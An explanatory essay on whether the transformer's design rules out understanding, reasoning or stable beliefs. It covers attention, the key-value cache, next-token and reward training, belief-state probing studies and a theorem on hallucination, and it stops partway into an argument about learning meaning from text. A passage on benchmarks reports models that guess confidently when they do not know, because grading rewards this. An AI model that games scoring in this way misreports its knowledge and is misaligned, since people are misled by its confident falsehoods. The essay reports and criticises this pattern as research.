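# Does the transformer's design rule out understanding, reasoning or stable beliefs?

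## How a transformer language model works, and how its design could rule something out

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. Almost all of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers, most of them at Google, introduced in 2017 for machine translation. A neural network does a lot of arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and the results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Today's large models have tens to hundreds of billions of weights.

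Much of the long-running dispute over whether transformer language models can understand what they write, reason about it or believe it concerns their behaviour, including which tests they pass and how they fail. Other arguments start from their design. The ethicist David Leslie, whom Keller and Eisenmann quote in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), describes the models as stitching strings of symbols together by the probability that they occur together, and infers that they "lack the basic capacities for intersubjectivity, semantics and ontology". *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article in the news outlet Transformer, describes researchers who think that the structure of language models can never represent the world as humans do. If they are right, no test score could change that conclusion. Judging such arguments requires some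 knowledge of how the models work.

### One sentence through the model

Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, uses the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" to show what a model receives as input. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. This sentence becomes ten tokens: "I", "'ve", "never", "tick", "led", "an", "ech", "id", "na" and "!". Tokens don't always follow grammatical boundaries. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4's tokenizer, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics".

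Suppose the model has the first seven tokens, up to "ech", and has to supply the eighth. It has to calculate the answer. Looking up what usually follows wouldn't work, since a Google search found no page containing the words "tickled an echidna" when Williamson was writing.

The calculation starts by swapping each token for a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned during training. In the base model of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, each vector has 512 entries. To mark the order of the tokens, the model adds a second vector that depends only on the position. In the notation of Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, the starting vector for token $w_i$ at position $i$ is

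$$x_i^{(0)} = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i),$$

where WE is the word embedding and PE the positional encoding. Vaswani and colleagues built their positional encoding from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, and found that learned position vectors worked about equally well.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in the original design. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part.

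Attention moves information between positions. At every position the layer multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information would help at this position, the key encodes what kind a position has to offer, and the value is the content it passes on. The layer compares the query at one position with the key at another by taking their dot product (multiply the entries pairwise, then add up). A large dot product means a good match. The full operation is

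$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns scores into weights that add up to one by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose attention at "ech" covers only two earlier positions, "tick" and "an", with dot products of 16 and 0. Keys in the original model have 64 entries, so the formula divides the dot products by 8, giving scores of 2 and 0. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, the weights are $7.39/8.39 \approx 0.88$ and $1/8.39 \approx 0.12$. The position "ech" therefore receives 0.88 times the value from "tick" plus 0.12 times the value from "an".

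In a decoder, the kind of transformer that generates text, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model sets the attention score for every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. So "ech" can draw on "never", which comes before it, but not the other way round. The original base model runs eight attention operations, or heads, in parallel in each layer, because a single weighted average would blur distinct pieces of information together. Each head has its own matrices.

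The feed-forward part works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2.$$

The feed-forward network expands the vector's 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces the negative ones with zero and reduces the result back to 512. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their result to the vector already at that position instead of overwriting it. This running total is called the residual stream. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may at first carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" occurs earlier in the text, attention can add information from that word to the vector, and the animal features fade.

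After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at "ech" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For example, "id" might get a probability of 0.97. A decoding rule then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that the forward pass is deterministic, so chance can enter only when the token is picked. The program appends "id" to the text and runs the model again to get "na", and again to get "!".

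The word "echidna" takes three tokens, and the model produces each in a separate pass. Every pass runs through the same number of layers, however hard the next token is to predict. This provably limits what the model can compute in a single pass, but it can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back.

### What later steps can read

A transformer carries stored keys and values from one step to the next as well as the text, so the common description of it as carrying only the text is half right. When the model processes "id" after "I've never tickled an ech", the keys and values from every layer at the seven earlier positions are still in memory, in the key-value cache. Attention at the new position reads them directly, so the model does not have to process the earlier text again. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes two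 phases of use. In the first, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In the second, it processes one new token at a time, adding a key and a value per layer and comparing the new query with all the stored keys.

Later positions can therefore use intermediate results as well as tokens. If the layers at "led" have already combined "tick" and "led" into a representation of tickling, later positions don't have to recompute it. But attention passes these results only to higher layers. Layer 5 at the new position, for example, reads keys and values computed from layer 4's output at earlier positions. The top layer's output at "led" can reach the bottom layer at "id" only through the tokens the model wrote in between.

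The cache also holds nothing beyond what the text already determines. With the same weights, the same tokens give the same keys and values, so an engineer could wipe the cache and rebuild it from the text. Keeping the cache just avoids recomputing them. This matters for whether a model can keep a choice that it has not written down.

The cache grows with every token, and Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues note in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) that it can become the largest use of memory when texts are long. Some systems discard part of it to save memory. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes the usual method, which gives each token an importance score and keeps only the highest-scoring tokens for future attention. Unlike the textbook design, such a system can attend to less than the full text, and a user could not easily notice the difference.

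A model's weights do not change during use. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes three things that people conflate as the model's "memory": what training left in the weights, what is in the current context, and what the surrounding product stores elsewhere (logs, user profiles, documents) and pastes into the prompt. A chatbot that greets a returning user by name is using the third. A model with fixed weights can still adapt a good deal within one context. For example, a model given a few English sentences with French translations, then a new English sentence, will translate the new one.

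### Pretraining and post-training

The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and, at each position, compares its probabilities with the token that really came next. The quantity to reduce, the loss, is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_1 t_2 \dots t_{i-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the actual token $t_i$ after the tokens before it. A confident wrong guess costs a lot and a confident right one almost nothing. Because every part of the network is differentiable, the training program can work out which small change to each weight would lower the loss. It makes those changes and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Williamson reproduces samples from a small transformer in training on Shakespeare: near-gibberish after 200 steps, passable imitation after 2,400.

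A model that has only been pretrained continues text the way its sources would, even when that means being rude or saying something false. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the developer trains it on examples of requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative responses, and a second model learns to predict their rankings as a score. The developer then trains the first model further, using that score as the reward. Developers of so-called reasoning models also train them to solve problems better by generating many intermediate tokens before the answer.

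Lin argues that post-training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the result is not an unchanged text predictor behind a polite mask. The model still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but these probabilities no longer estimate how a page on the internet would continue.

### Arguments from design

An impossibility argument about such a system has a simple form:

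1. The system has feature F.
2. Nothing with feature F can have property C.
3. So the system lacks C.

F might be "learned from text alone" or "has a fixed number of layers", and C might be understanding. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Premise 1 is sometimes out of date, because a model connected to a search engine or a calculator is no longer confined to what it learned in training. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected OpenAI's Codex model, unchanged, to the web interfaces of a US biotechnology database. It scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions where language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A critic can fairly reply that the argument was always about the model without tools, but then its conclusion is also limited to that model.

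It can also be hard to find out whether a commercial product has F, because leading laboratories do not publish their full architectures. Official information about GPT-4 was so scarce that Millière and Buckner could report only that it was widely believed to be a transformer, and Williamson calls many details of post-training at the leading laboratories closely guarded secrets. A product that looks like one model may be several, with a router that sends each query to one of them. Some recent models, such as AI21's Jamba, also mix attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of fixed size from token to token. An argument that assumes a model carries no such summary does not apply to these models without changes.

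The argument depends mostly on premise 2, the bridging premise, which too often is defended only by describing the system in different words. Millière and Buckner call this the Redescription Fallacy, the mistake of concluding that a system cannot have some capacity because its workings can be described in more mundane terms, such as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, and that a brain cannot think because it is only cells firing. The mundane description may be true, but the argument needs a further reason why a system that fits it could not also have the capacity.

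Pointing out the fallacy doesn't show that transformers do understand. A piano with its strings cut is also made of hammers and wood, but it can't play music. Some premises linking a transformer's design to a missing ability do have real support. Theorems show that, under precise assumptions, a network of fixed depth cannot solve certain problems in a single pass. The dispute is then over whether those problems have much to do with reasoning, and whether the assumptions fit a model that can write any number of intermediate tokens.

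Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, distinguish arguments that rule out mental states from a milder kind, which holds that mental explanations are superfluous. According to the milder argument, if next-token prediction already explains why a model produces apparent assertions, there is no need to bring in beliefs. Even if this argument succeeds, it gives a reason to stop attributing beliefs to the model but does not show that the model could not have them. Grzankowski and colleagues also doubt that it often succeeds, because it requires the two explanations to compete, and frequently they do not. For example, predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is itself a small exercise in logic. They accept that the argument has more force against reports of conscious experience, since a model whose training text is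 full of such reports would produce them whether or not it felt anything.

### "Cannot", "does not" and "was not trained to"

Many arguments that the transformer's design rules something out rest on a list of failures. A failure shows that a given model did not do something on a given input, but the design rules it out only if no setting of the weights would make the model do it. A model can also fail because training did not produce a suitable setting, even though one exists.

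In a well-known example, many models failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer. If the word is split into "str", "aw" and "berry", the model has no direct access to its letters, and the mistake is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. A different tokenizer would have removed the obstacle without any change to the transformer's layers.

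Bachmann and Nagarajan, in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), trace a planning failure to next-token training and state explicitly that the transformer architecture does not cause it. Their result is evidence against one way of training, so a critic who cites it against transformers in general reads too much into it.

The design may also allow a capacity that a particular model has only weakly or not at all. For example, the cache lets a model use an early position to prepare information for later tokens, but whether models do so is an empirical question. Wu and colleagues, in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), found little of this in small models like GPT-2 and more in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that in Gemma 2, a Google model, features prepared for later use contributed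 less to the prediction of future tokens than ordinary features did. That result supports a simpler explanation, that predicting nearby tokens takes similar information.

One solid case of a system with both F and C refutes the bridging premise, but even a thousand failures to find C in systems with F would leave it unproven.

### Weaker and stronger senses

The words for C must also be defined, because it is easy to prove that models lack something in one sense of a word and then claim that they lack it in another.

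Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of measured distances, while EQUATION computes $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$ and ignores air resistance. On a test that favours the table, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%, but LOOK-UP has no answer for a time that is not in its table. In a weaker sense, understanding a subject means being able to use information about it correctly over a wide range of cases, including new ones. EQUATION has some of this ability and LOOK-UP very little. In a stronger sense, the ability must also come from an internal model whose structure matches the subject. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes this as having an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the subject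 and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks that present systems often meet this standard but fall short of the scientific ideal, partly because their internal terms do not correspond to those of the subject and unify it only weakly.

A system reasons in the weaker sense if it reliably solves problems that need several steps, including problems it has not seen before. It reasons in the stronger sense if its answers also depend on those steps. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might answer "Austin" because it has stored "Dallas" and "Austin" as a pair, or because it gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Only the second method would count as reasoning in the stronger sense, and it should also work for other cities and states.

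In the weaker, functional sense, a belief is a state that represents something as true, fits with other such states and guides what the system says and does. Grzankowski and colleagues observe that a chess computer has beliefs under a very coarse account, while a very fine one may require discomfort at contrary evidence, as in humans. In the stronger sense used here, a belief must have a lasting holder. The same belief has to persist across conversations and roles, and change in response to evidence but not mere insistence. Lin denies that current models have unified beliefs of this kind and would use the word "belief" only for carefully specified functional roles.

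Experiments can test for all six of these senses, though some are much easier to test for than others. They cannot test for a sense that requires felt experience, such as knowing what grief is like from having grieved. Chen and colleagues note that there is no accepted way to measure experience. Some philosophers also require a certain history, for instance that an understanding of strawberries must trace back to actual strawberries. The facts about a model's training are mostly known, and the disagreement is about whether contact with strawberries through other people's writing is enough.

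### Tests, probes and interventions

Behavioural tests give a model questions and score its answers. They provide direct evidence about the weaker senses if the questions are new to the model, which is hard to ensure. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks memorised the answers to huge sets of examples with random labels, where there was no rule to learn, so a high score on familiar material may show only that the model stored the answers. They treat the idea that a language model is a look-up table as the default hypothesis that evidence must overturn. Tests on fresh problems, with altered wording or greater length, can make that hypothesis very unlikely, but they are poor at distinguishing between mechanisms that give the same answers.

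To build a probe, a researcher records a model's internal activations on many inputs and trains a simple classifier to read some fact from them. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe by Bürger and colleagues that judged whether statements were true from the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. It was right 94% of the time on a test set of unambiguous truths and lies. This shows that the activations at that layer contain information that separates true statements from false ones, in a form that a simple classifier can pick up. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information. The classifier may also be detecting something that merely tends to accompany truth in the chosen examples.

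To find out whether the model uses the information a probe detects, a researcher has to change that information and see what happens. In the Dallas case, that would mean finding the activations that seem to stand for Texas, replacing them with those for California, and running the remaining layers. If the output changes from Austin to Sacramento, the model was using the intermediate step. If it stays at Austin, either the model doesn't use what the probe found or it has a second route to the answer. Claims of understanding and reasoning in the stronger senses require this kind of evidence. Keller and Eisenmann report that tracing such circuits takes a great deal of hand labelling and succeeds for only some kinds of prompt. An artificial change can also push a network into a state that no ordinary text would produce, in which case the output reveals little about how the model normally works.

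## Training to predict the next token

Averaged over a large body of text, the loss that pretraining reduces approximates a quantity called cross-entropy. For a given context, let $p(t)$ be the probability that token $t$ really comes next and $q(t)$ the probability the model gives it. The cross-entropy is

$$H(p,q)=-\sum_t p(t)\log q(t)=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model's average loss can be lower than this. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

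Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the likely continuation of a text, whether or not it is true or follows from what came before. Suppose that 70% of the texts containing "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is" continue with "visible" and 30% with "invisible" (the numbers are invented). A model that gives "visible" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms. A model that gives it 0.1 is much closer to the facts but has a loss of 1.64, so pretraining would push it towards the popular mistake.

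The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave this criticism its best-known name in 2021, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means random. They argued that a language model strings together pieces of language from its training text according to how likely they are to combine, without any reference to meaning. Much of the paper was about the environmental and social harms of large models, but "stochastic parrot" became shorthand for the view that these models only imitate. Bender's octopus argument is a separate one, about whether meaning can be learned from text alone.

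### Language models as Markov chains

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, states the parrot claim mathematically, using Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, generated English this way in 1948. As Williamson recounts, Shannon opened a random book, read until a given word turned up, wrote down the word after it, and looked for that word in the same way. One result, which begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER", makes no sense as a whole, although each word fits the one before it.

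A transformer takes far more context into account, but the amount is still limited. If the context holds at most $L$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$, the model is a function

$$\kappa_\theta: V^{\leq L}\to\Delta(V),$$

which assigns to each context a probability distribution over the next token. Mathematicians call such a function a Markov kernel. Running it repeatedly gives a Markov chain whose state is the last $L$ tokens.

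Højer then surveys definitions of reasoning and summarizes them as thinking about something logically and systematically to reach a conclusion. For such a system, Højer translates this into two conditions. First, rewording a problem without changing its logic should change the model's probabilities by no more than a small amount $\epsilon$. Second, if $y$ follows from $x$ by a logical rule, the model should give $y$ a probability of at least $1-\delta$ after $x$, with $\delta$ small. For example, after "If it rains, the match is off. It is raining", the model should be nearly certain that the match is off.

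Cross-entropy training enforces neither condition. It fits the frequencies in the data, so Højer attributes any apparent logic in the output to regularities the data happened to contain. On this view, writing out intermediate steps makes no difference in principle, because each step applies the same kernel again. Højer concludes that language models perform inference in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample, and that researchers should stop calling it reasoning.

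The Markov description is correct, but it rules out very little. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, the chain has $(10^5)^{1000}=10^{5000}$ possible full contexts. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, so no machine could store a table with a row for each context. The model has to calculate the row it needs, and the Markov description doesn't specify how. A program that looks up stored answers can have the same transition probabilities as one that works them out.

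Any device with finite memory also fits the description of a finite Markov chain. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits, and its next state depends only on its present state and its input. If it runs a correct proof checker, it is a Markov chain that accepts only valid steps. Being a finite Markov chain therefore doesn't rule out logical reliability.

A short context limits what a model can predict correctly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both contexts end in "out of", so the model must treat them alike, and they prove that it gets at least half of the completions wrong. A transformer avoids this problem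 because it can attend to "She" or "He".

Højer's remaining objection is the missing guarantee of invariance. If reasoning requires exact invariance, then people don't reason either. Højer takes the principle from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose best-known experiments showed that many people reverse a choice when the same outcomes are described as lives lost instead of lives saved. If approximate invariance is enough, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ can be measured in each model, as Højer proposes. But Højer adds that good results would show only that the kernel is stable. By that standard, no possible behaviour would count as reasoning. The conclusion then depends on the word "thinking" in the definition, because the argument gives no separate reason why a system with a Markov kernel could not think.

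Training to predict the next token does not enforce logic, but this does not mean it discourages logic. When the training text contains valid arguments, a model lowers its loss by predicting their conclusions correctly.

### What good prediction demands

Williamson gives two examples to show how much prediction can depend on context and knowledge of the subject. A reader who has seen only the opening lines of Mary Everest Boole's *Philosophy and Fun of Algebra* (1909), which mention a monkey called Genius, can make only loose guesses about the next word. In the second example, a proof from a textbook on algebraic geometry, the hidden token is the name of a particular point. A reader who knows some geometry and has the previous page can be almost certain which point it is. Someone who knows only what proofs look like can tell only that a point's name is missing. Williamson concludes that a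 system that is very good at predicting the next token must have some sort of understanding.

A simpler case shows exactly what information a predictor needs. Suppose someone picks one of two coins, each with probability one half, and flips it repeatedly. One coin is fair and the other lands heads 90% of the time. The text records only the flips, for example HHH. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin is biased is then

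$$\frac{0.5\times0.9^3}{0.5\times0.9^3+0.5\times0.5^3}=\frac{0.3645}{0.4270}\approx0.85,$$

and the probability of another head is $0.85\times0.9+0.15\times0.5\approx0.84$. If the next flip is a tail, the probability of the biased coin falls to about 0.54 and that of a head on the following flip to about 0.72.

To reach the lowest possible loss, a predictor has to track the evidence about which coin is in use, although the text never mentions the coin. Two simpler methods give different numbers. Copying the observed frequency would give another head a probability of 1 after HHH, and ignoring the history would always give 0.70.

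That doesn't show how the predictor does it, because a table of every sequence of up to 20 flips, with about two million rows, would also work. In this example, the chance of a head is always $0.5+0.4b$, where $b$ is the probability that the coin is the biased one. Anyone can calculate $b$ from the model's output, so finding it inside the model would not be surprising. A better test would use two situations in which the next token has the same probabilities but the hidden causes differ.

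### Belief states in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move randomly between hidden states and emit a token with each move. One of their example processes emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Someone who starts watching partway through and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next, followed by a 0. Someone who sees "10" can't tell whether that 0 was the random bit or the start of a new cycle. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the probabilities for the tokens after it differ.

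The probabilities of the hidden states, given the tokens so far, are what they call a belief state. If $\eta$ is the list of these probabilities, seeing token $x$ changes it to

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from one hidden state to another, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. The update is Bayes' rule again, and the coin example is the special case in which the hidden state never changes.

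One of the processes in the experiments had three hidden states, so each belief state was a point in a triangle whose corners represented certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers in the model's final residual stream for every input and used linear regression to predict the belief states from them. This recovered the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the regression no longer recovered the fractal and put every point near the centre of the triangle.

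A second process emitted two random bits and then a bit that was 1 if the two differed and 0 if they matched. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the model's internal representations corresponded closely to distances between the true belief states ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and much less closely to distances between next-token probabilities ($R^2=0.31$). The model kept distinctions that make no difference to the next token's probabilities but can matter for later tokens. Training also scores the model's predictions of those later tokens.

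The processes in these experiments had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the models carried out Bayesian updating. They also cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the two-bit task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so good prediction doesn't require this geometry. Other researchers found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which suggests that it comes from learning to predict and not from anything specific to transformers.

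Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, performed the missing intervention in a task similar to the coin example. Their sequences are made of shuffled groups of three symbols. One symbol, the parent, has a positive or negative value, and each of two child symbols independently shares that value with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. Each probability has its own set of symbols. When the probability is 0.8, one positive child makes a positive parent 80% likely, two make it 94% likely, and two that disagree leave it at 50%.

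Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 models, each with only 4,051 parameters. For one set of symbols, no model was trained to predict the parent after both children. The models still made reasonable predictions there, although they gave two agreeing children too little weight. The attention layer produced a direction that represented whether the evidence pointed to positive, negative or neither, and a later rescaling step strengthened the signal when two children agreed. When Mohammadpour and Franke moved the activations along that direction, the predictions for the parent and for the unseen second child changed together, by about the amounts that Bayes' rule prescribes. At least in this small task, the models use what they represent about the hidden cause.

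Other work suggests that training doesn't always produce the ideal predictor directly. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that were each generated from five hidden processes. A full joint belief state would need 242 dimensions, but tracking the processes separately needs only 10. When the processes were independent, the models ended up using about 10. When the processes depended on each other in ways that made separate tracking inaccurate, the models still began with separate tracking and added dimensions only later in training.

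Evidence from large language models is much thinner. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged in a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Of 13 candidates, 5 passed a test that required position within the shape to predict the next token better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed. Only one of the five also did well when Levinson changed the activations to steer the output. That group seemed to track grammatical person ("I", "you" or "they"), but the evaluating model could barely recognise text from the corner for "you". Levinson calls the findings preliminary. Nobody knows the true hidden states for natural text, so the geometry can't be checked against them as it can for the artificial processes. Board games are a useful middle case because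 the position is known even when the training text lists only the moves.

In all this work, "belief state" is a technical term for a probability distribution over hidden states. A program that estimates a ship's position from radar readings has one too. Some of the wording suggests more than the mathematics establishes. For example, *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which extends the theory to several agents that exchange information, describes belief geometry as a kind of universal representation of an agent's "state of mind". A belief in the functional sense also has to fit with other beliefs and guide what the system says and does, and a belief state about a random bit barely meets those conditions.

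### The objective and the mechanism

These experiments support Scott Alexander's distinction, in the Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), between two levels of description: what a training process selects for and how the resulting system works. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone solving an equation is not thinking about either. Likewise, next-token training selected a language model's weights for prediction, but we can't infer from this alone what those weights compute.

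Alexander's example is Anthropic's study of how its model Claude predicts line breaks. A line break is a token, so this is a case of next-token prediction. The model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position on a twisting curve in a six-dimensional space, and it compares that number with others by rotating such curves. Nobody could have inferred this mechanism from the training objective.

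Alexander also claims that the brain itself learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, so that people are predictors on the same level as language models. This claim depends on predictive coding, a theory of the brain that a critic may not accept, but the distinction between levels doesn't need it. Still, Alexander's reply shows only that a model trained to predict may do more than match patterns. A model could have a mechanism for placing line breaks but only memorised phrases for ethics. The objective also affects the model, as Alexander allows when he says that the particular prediction task shapes a system's strengths and weaknesses.

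For current assistants the premise about the objective is out of date as well. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to increase the average reward $R(x,y)$ that the model earns for its whole responses $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R(x,y)].$$

The formula contains no reference text to imitate. If the reward is 1 for an accurate answer about the Great Wall and 0 for an inaccurate one, the highest-scoring model never outputs "visible", however many web pages contain that claim.

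Downes (2026), in *"Next-token predictor" is the wrong mental model for LLMs*, repeats a chess comparison by the writer Garrin McGoldrick. One program predicts the move a grandmaster would probably make, while another, trained partly on games it generated itself, chooses the move most likely to win. Both output a next move, but it would be strange to call the second a next-move predictor. Downes puts contemporary language models in the second group, though more exactly they start out like the first program and then receive some training like the second's.

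The change is visible in GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated. For instance, about 80% of the answers to which it gave a probability of 0.8 were right. Its calibration was worse after reinforcement learning, as one would expect once training no longer aims at accurate probabilities.

A reward doesn't have to track truth or valid reasoning either. People who rank responses may prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest "I don't know", and a checker that tests only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess. Reinforcement learning removes one argument that models can't aim at truth, but whether a given model does so depends on what its developer rewarded.

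### What the hallucination theorem proves

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model produces. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, pretraining leads to such errors even if every statement in the training text is true.

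The proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. Divide the plausible texts into a set $\mathcal V$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal E$ of errors. Then make up a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if one counts a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of items it gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid"), then the probability $\mathrm{err}$ that the model generates an error satisfies

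$$\mathrm{err}\;\geq\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta.$$

The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, $\delta$ (unrelated to Højer's $\delta$), measures a weak form of miscalibration: the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts counted as valid and the total the training distribution gives them. Cross-entropy training tends to make this gap small, because if it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss.

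Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't tell the right date from the wrong ones for someone who never appears in its training text. To estimate how common such cases are, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of items occurring exactly once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. They show that for arbitrary facts like these, the error rate is at least the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, minus some corrections. If that share is 20% for a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples about birthdays, their formula gives a minimum error rate of about 18%. Country capitals appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

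The result applies to any method that fits a probability distribution to text, not just to transformers or to models that predict one word at a time. Kalai and Vempala had already said of an earlier version, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, that the cause has nothing to do with the transformer architecture. The theorem is therefore not evidence of a flaw in the transformer's design.

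The theorem also doesn't prove that a finished assistant has to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates, because it answers only what it can with a database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem implies that this system must be badly calibrated as a model of text, but that isn't a defect in an assistant. Post-training can make a model more like this system.

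The theorem also leaves open whether a model can distinguish truth from falsehood where there is a pattern to learn. The set $\mathcal E$ can be any set of texts that someone has labelled as errors, and the proof doesn't depend on what the texts mean. The bound for one-off facts doesn't apply to arithmetic or logic, because these follow rules. A model may still fail at them, but for a different reason, such as a context that is too short, as in the trigram example.

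Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations after post-training on the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. They suggest telling the model that an error loses points, for example 3. An answer that is 60% likely to be right then has an expected score of $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better.

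*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature* in 2026, tested this idea on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This method reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score. Without the method, all four models guessed so often that they scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 points per error, although they could have scored zero by never answering.

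## Learning meaning from text alone

Some arguments against language models concern what pretraining rewards, but another concerns what its data leave out. The best-known version comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (NLU stands for natural language understanding). They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a file. Meaning is a set of pairs $(e,i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent that speakers can use it to convey. "Open the window!", for example, goes with a wish about an actual window. To understand an expression is to get from $e$ to $i$. The argument then runs:

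1. Meaning relates linguistic form to something outside language.
2. Text contains only form, which gives a learner too little to recover that relation.
3. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

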